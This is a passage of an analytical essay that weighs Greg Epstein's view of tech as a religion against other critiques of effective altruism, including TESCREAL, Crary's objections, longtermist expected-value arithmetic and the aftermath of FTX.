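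### MacAskill's answer and the reforms

MacAskill's first public response, in November 2022, blamed Bankman-Fried, though he also reproached himself for being deceived. He wrote that effective altruists had stressed honesty, integrity and common-sense moral limits for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he must have thought these principles did not apply to him. The movement's books support MacAskill's claim that it had stressed these principles. In *The Precipice*, published two years before the collapse, Ord warned that one person acting without integrity could damage the whole cause's reputation. But Ord's readers could not inspect FTX, and the people closest to Bankman-Fried did not act on the warning in time.

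MacAskill later gave a less simple account in a 2024 episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, drawing on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals. He said that most fraudsters fail to think of what they are doing as fraud; they are not simply bad people, and they don't weigh the gains against the risk of punishment. If Bankman-Fried was like that, he needed no doctrine to excuse his theft, because he never admitted to himself that it was theft. His insistence that FTX had suffered a mere bank run fits this account. But the account is harder to reconcile with the appeals court's conclusion that he falsified business records to conceal his transactions, since people seldom hide what they believe to be innocent.

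Effective altruists still disagree about Bankman-Fried. In a podcast announced on their forum as *Austin Chen on Winning and SBF*, Chen, who works at the charitable funding platform Manifund, argued that people had been unwise to demonise him and that he should be "freed and put back to work", but neither host was persuaded.

The movement's institutions did more than rebrand. Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Mintz, a law firm that Effective Ventures had hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry and concluded that the trustees had met their legal duties. Effective Ventures, MacAskill's old umbrella body, then began to split into independent organisations,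 so that it no longer ran most of the movement's best-known projects.

Those inquiries are good evidence against any suggestion that effective altruists were accomplices. They are weaker evidence against Epstein's criticism, because people can meet their legal duties and still be too impressed by a donor to ask awkward questions. The movement also still depends on a few very rich people after the collapse of FTX, since Moskovitz and Tuna continue to supply much of its money.

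## How does his critique compare with others, and how do effective altruists reply?

No effective altruist appears to have answered Epstein by name, though members of the movement have written long replies to other critics, some of whom share his view that Silicon Valley has a religion. The closest to a direct exchange is a May 2026 Religion News Service article, *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, which quotes Epstein, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist and effective altruist community.

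### One faith or seven?

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as a single bundle. Transhumanism, the hope of using technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind, is at its core. Extropians and cosmists want new kinds of mind to settle space, and singularitarians look forward to the superhuman AI that would make this possible. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, study how to reason better.

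Torres left the evangelical Christianity of their childhood and has acknowledged that transhumanism then filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an apostate from that movement too. Like Epstein, they see a heaven in the promised digital paradise. They also see a form of resurrection in the option of freezing the bodies of people who die too early.

Epstein attributes the likeness to psychology, saying that anxious people have always thought about death and the future this way. Gebru and Torres explain it by historical descent, tracing the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Their paper is summarised on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread among the people trying to build AGI. One link is the biologist Julian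 Huxley, an outspoken eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

Intellectual descent from eugenicists is, by itself, weak evidence against effective altruism. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped to found modern statistics, were eugenicists, and nobody distrusts a medical trial for using their methods. Critics have to show that the old attitudes survive. Crary comes closer to doing so in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, which cites a longtermist's argument that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future because people there are more innovative. That is an ugly conclusion, and he reached it by longtermist reasoning. But effective altruists' money for global health goes overwhelmingly to poor countries, so few of them can be acting on it.

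Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that people in Silicon Valley share many premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. They suggest that a medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, since both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres mistakes these shared premises for shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to wipe out humanity, while Andreessen condemns any delay. Many effective altruists fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

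Torres has since narrowed the claim. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres counts someone as a "TESCREAList" if they think humanity ought to create a posthuman species, and includes effective altruism mainly because longtermism grew out of it. By that test, a donor who buys bednets and has no interest in posthumans is not a TESCREAList, even though effective altruism is part of the acronym.

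Brennan's objection applies only partly to Epstein. Epstein also groups people who disagree, as when he moves from Kurzweil to the effective altruists, but he expects believers to quarrel. He told Religion News Service that the disputes over AI are "internecine skirmishes" between sects or denominations. Catholics and Protestants fought wars while sharing most of a creed. Brennan partly agrees with Epstein. They told the same reporter that many rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar, just as Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran.

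But if Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, belong to one religion, knowing a person's religion tells you very little about what they will do. Believers can also call each other religious as an attack. After an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen blamed the preachers of an "apocalypse cult", meaning people like Yudkowsky, who had denounced the attack.

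Brennan also answers Torres's description of a secular religion invented by atheists who missed the hope that traditional religion provides. Brennan says that atheists have sought meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if working together for a better world makes a religion, Brennan is all for religion. This reply is more awkward for Epstein, a humanist chaplain who led a congregation of atheists for years on much the same principle. He can hardly object to effective altruism for acting as a religion, so his complaint has to be about what it teaches and how it treats people.

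### Climate change and moral arithmetic

Brennan thinks the quarrel over priorities is really about facts. People who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and those who don't expect this worry more about climate change. Brennan points out that longtermism, if anything, makes climate change more important. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, and at those odds someone who counts every future generation should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Brennan adds that people work on AI risk because they think the danger is likely and near, and that hardly anyone does so because of a one-in-a-billion chance multiplied by a vast future.

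That is fair as a description of motives, but the moral theory matters more than Brennan allows. Suppose that a climate disaster has a 1 per cent chance of killing four billion people, after which the survivors recover completely, and that a pandemic has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion. The expected deaths among people alive today are:

Climate: 0.01 × 4 billion = 40 million

Pandemic: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

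On this count the climate disaster is five times as bad. The ranking reverses, with no change in the facts, if the count includes the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate. The pandemic would prevent all of them, which adds 0.001 × 10¹⁶, or ten trillion, lives to its expected loss and makes the loss from the climate disaster tiny by comparison.

Crary objects to this reasoning. She is appalled that Ord and MacAskill find it relevant to ask whether global heating would kill everyone or "only" billions, and that MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming. She also calls critics' usual complaint, that longtermists enrich themselves by indulging their donors' techno-utopian fantasies, "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete". Much of what Epstein says about money in his interviews is a complaint of this kind.

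Crary's own objection is to the method. Effective altruists try to measure wellbeing impartially so that they can compare a bednet in Malawi with a vaccine in Peru. She argues that nobody can recognise an injustice from such a detached standpoint, because understanding why one group is poor and another rich requires knowing their history. Effective altruists therefore prefer remedies that leave the economic system alone, and people who have profited from that system are happy to fund them. She would not be satisfied if the movement gave up longtermism and went back to bednets, as Peter Singer in effect proposes.

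Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, makes a more practical version of the point in his interview with Torres, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*. He recalls a party where an effective altruist told a law student not to work in legal aid, since someone else would take the job and she could donate more from a Wall Street salary. Robinson thinks it would be much easier for the state to tax everyone on Wall Street than for one person to work there and give her income away. He is probably right about the sums, but a student choosing a job this year can't set the tax rate.

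Crary also co-edited *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of essays mostly about effective altruism and animals. Its contributors describe harms such as grassroots activists losing grants. Defenders of effective altruism reply that the contributors never weigh these harms against the good the same money did elsewhere. One chapter does offer the kind of evidence a careful funder would want, arguing that campaigns for cage-free eggs may backfire in India because they teach middle-class shoppers to prefer eggs from cage-free factory farms even though eggs from free-roaming hens are still on sale.

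Crary leaves out these calculations deliberately because she thinks they hide injustice. But a funder with a million dollars has to choose between an animal sanctuary and a malaria programme, and refusing to compare them doesn't help the people or animals who miss out. Her argument is stronger when nobody has a good way to measure the benefits. An impartial observer could count the benefits of the American civil rights movement today, but would have struggled to estimate them in 1955, when the movement needed the money.

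In her April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary moved closer to both Torres and Epstein. She recounted how Bostrom joined the Extropians' email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and then restated transhumanist ideas in the language of academic philosophy. She argued that longtermism now gives AI companies an excuse, because biased algorithms and devastating energy use look like minor problems if AGI is humanity's most important philanthropic project. Yudkowsky, however, has no use for this excuse because he wants the companies to stop.

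Crary also called some beliefs about the imminence of AGI "more religious than scientific". She argues that runaway self-improvement would require agency, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether one should act on it, and she sees no reason to expect this of language models. Models already work as agents in the ordinary sense on long software tasks. They may lack the reflection Crary has in mind, but it isn't clear that a system needs it to write a better version of itself or to do serious damage.

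### Are the promises plausible?

The science journalist Adam Becker is much more dismissive of the technologists' prophecies than Epstein is. In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) disputes the promise that trillions of people will live in space, practically immortal and served by superintelligent machines. According to the publisher's summary, he finds no good evidence that any of this will or should happen, and he thinks fear of a rogue AI draws effort away from problems like climate change.

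A longtermist could concede much of this. Becker's case against space colonies doesn't affect Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes no such colonies. To undermine the movement's present priorities, he also has to show that rogue AI is implausible, which has become harder as AI systems have improved.

### An objection from inside

In *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum accepts much of what Crary rejects. The writer believes that future people matter, that ethics is mostly about consequences, and that reducing existential risk is important. The writer objects only to the strong form of longtermism, which puts the far future first.

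The argument begins with figures from MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who defend the strong view. They estimate that $100 given to GiveWell's top charities saves 0.025 of a life, or one life for $4,000. They also expect about 10²⁴ future people. For $100 spent on existential risk to do as much good, it must therefore lower the risk by:

0.025 ÷ 10²⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶

The writer calculates that, at that rate, it would be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower the risk by half a trillionth of a percentage point.

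The writer then imagines a funder choosing between two grants. One would pay legal scholars to draft a model treaty on the settlement of space, in case a conflict there should one day threaten humanity. The other would pay for medicine to prevent malaria in Nigeria. To see how the choice works, suppose that each grant is $1 million and that the malaria programme is as good as GiveWell's top charities, so that it saves 250 lives. Suppose also that the scholars have one chance in 10²⁰ of preventing extinction:

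10²⁴ lives × 10⁻²⁰ = 10,000 lives

On this estimate, the treaty is easily the better choice. But if the true chance is a hundred times smaller, the treaty would save only 100 lives in expectation and would be the worse choice. Nobody could tell those two chances apart, and the funder has not yet asked whether any government listens to these scholars.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls this way of deciding "sequence thinking". The funder makes a best guess at each step, multiplies the guesses together and accepts the answer. In what he calls "cluster thinking", the funder weighs several considerations, such as the strength of the evidence and the record of the people asking for money, and lets no single one overrule the rest. The treaty would do badly on most of these considerations.

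The writer gives two main reasons to expect better results from cluster thinking. First, an option that looks thousands of times better than all the others probably looks that way because of a mistake, much as an investor who spots an obvious bargain should wonder why professionals haven't bought it. Second, people running a malaria programme can count cases and improve their work, but the scholars would never learn whether they had prevented an extinction.

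A defender of expected value can answer that a good calculation would already include these suspicions by giving very low odds to anything that looks too good to be true. The writer thinks this is basically correct, but that a rough rule may work better because it is often hard to know how low the odds should be. Other effective altruists reply that the strong view makes no practical difference, because the risks are high enough to worry anyone who has grandchildren. The writer answers that it matters for long shots like the treaty, which only an enormous future could justify.

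This is close to Epstein's complaint that effective altruists trust data as an exact guide to life, but it specifies which numbers deserve distrust, namely those that no later result could correct. Its modest remedy is to fund the well-supported work on existential risk while continuing to help people alive today. Brennan writes that the large funders already behave roughly like this, taking the easiest opportunities in many causes instead of putting everything into the cause that has the most.

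### A question or an ideology?

Robinson says he is a socialist because he is a lower-case effective altruist, someone who cares about other people and tries to help them well. Many members of the movement would say that upper-case Effective Altruism requires nothing more. Helen Toner, an early supporter, wrote the best-known statement of this view, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, in 2014. She wrote that feminists answer the question of whether men and women should be equal, while effective altruists only ask how to do the most good with the resources they have. In her view, their favoured causes are best guesses, and they should sincerely want outsiders to persuade them that some other cause is better.

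Toner's question rests on some beliefs, although her view implies that effective altruism has no creed. It assumes that very different kinds of good can be compared, and that results matter more than, say, whether the donor's country once plundered the recipient's. Somebody else might ask what a virtuous person would do, or which institutions cause the most suffering. Toner agreed with a commenter that the movement also has a method, which includes impartiality and the use of evidence. She added that she had only meant to change how people thought about the movement, not to define it formally.

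Some members go further and say effective altruism is plainly an ideology, because its followers overlook causes that their own arguments would support. The usual case for working on AI safety is that experts take the danger seriously, the stakes are enormous and few people are working on it. The same case can be made for the philosophy of religion. A sizeable minority of philosophers believe in God, many religions teach that unbelievers will suffer for eternity, and hardly anyone funds a systematic comparison of the evidence for each faith. Effective altruists could reply that the religious claims are much less likely to be true, or that further research would not settle them. Those replies are reasonable, but they depend on a view of the world that goes beyond the question of how to do the most good.

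Toner's best evidence is that effective altruists do change their minds. 80,000 Hours, once known for advising people to earn to give, now puts its active effort into AI, while few churches change their central teaching within a decade. But this doesn't exclude effective altruism from Epstein's definition of religion, which requires institutions, identities and rituals as well as beliefs, because a movement could revise all its conclusions and still bind its members together.

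### Prosecutors and chaplains

Preston Gralla thinks the religious comparison leads Epstein to the wrong remedy. In his *Book Review* for the Arts Fuse, Gralla praises the analysis, especially the chapter on hierarchy, where Epstein reports that white men control 93 per cent of venture capital. But he finds the solutions "bland, vague, and toothless". For instance, Epstein recommends flattening tech companies' hierarchies without explaining how. Gralla concludes that tech is a hard-nosed business and that only strict regulation and determined prosecutors can restrain it.

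Epstein usually answers the point about business by saying that tech has taken over all of capitalism. He told Hendrix that every industry of any size is now a tech industry, and that an interviewer had assured him this was true even of basket weaving. That explains why he wants a broader word than "industry", but it gives regulators no guidance. He and Gralla are closer on the remedy than the review suggests, since Epstein also called in that conversation for real regulations and for breaking up the biggest powers in tech. Gralla compares Epstein's proposals with the guitars that Catholic reformers brought to mass in the 1960s, which did nothing to stop priests from abusing children. But the Church needed prosecutors even though it was a religion, so this example also counts against a strict choice between treating tech as a religion and treating it as a business.

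Erhardt Graeff, who studies technology as culture, has the opposite reaction in *Tech Agnostic book review*. He finds the religious lens useful because scholars like him often miss the importance of faith and attribute to hucksters the beliefs that people hold for deeper reasons. The book persuaded him to call himself a tech agnostic. But he learned nothing new about the ethical failings of tech, and he thinks an essay could have made the book's main argument.

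The most original part of Epstein's critique comes from his work as a chaplain. He told the Center for Humane Technology about what he calls the drama of the gifted technologist, adapting the title of a book by the psychologist Alice Miller. Miller described children who learn that their worth depends entirely on being exceptional, and who feel worthless if they are ordinary. Epstein meets many such people, often students, whose success has not made them happy and whose inventions don't always make others happy.

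He was talking about technologists in general, but effective altruists would probably recognise the problem. Toner's essay mentions questions that newcomers ask, such as how much they must donate to count as effective altruists and how they could justify spending money on anything beyond bare survival. She thought these questions probably had no useful answers and blamed the movement's name for provoking them. A chaplain would be more likely to ask what the newcomer was afraid of. The other critics pay little attention to such fears. Crary and Torres write about the people the movement neglects, and the internal critics write about whether its calculations are right.

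Epstein's concern with relationships also shapes his idea of reform. He told the Center for Humane Technology that the real solutions are learning to trust one another and to treat each person with dignity, and that religion "must be reformed", not "erased". He looks for reformers among people whom technology has already harmed or excluded. One is Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher who showed him around Detroit, where thousands of cameras monitor residents. Gilliard told him that the tech apocalypse is already here but unevenly distributed.

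Epstein is a more moderate critic than Torres, who has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation. Brennan objects that premature babies depend on machines to stay alive. Epstein does not oppose such machines. He told Hendrix that there is no period of history he would fully want to go back to, and that he wants technologists who can use their tools to heal people while admitting how easily others will abuse those tools.
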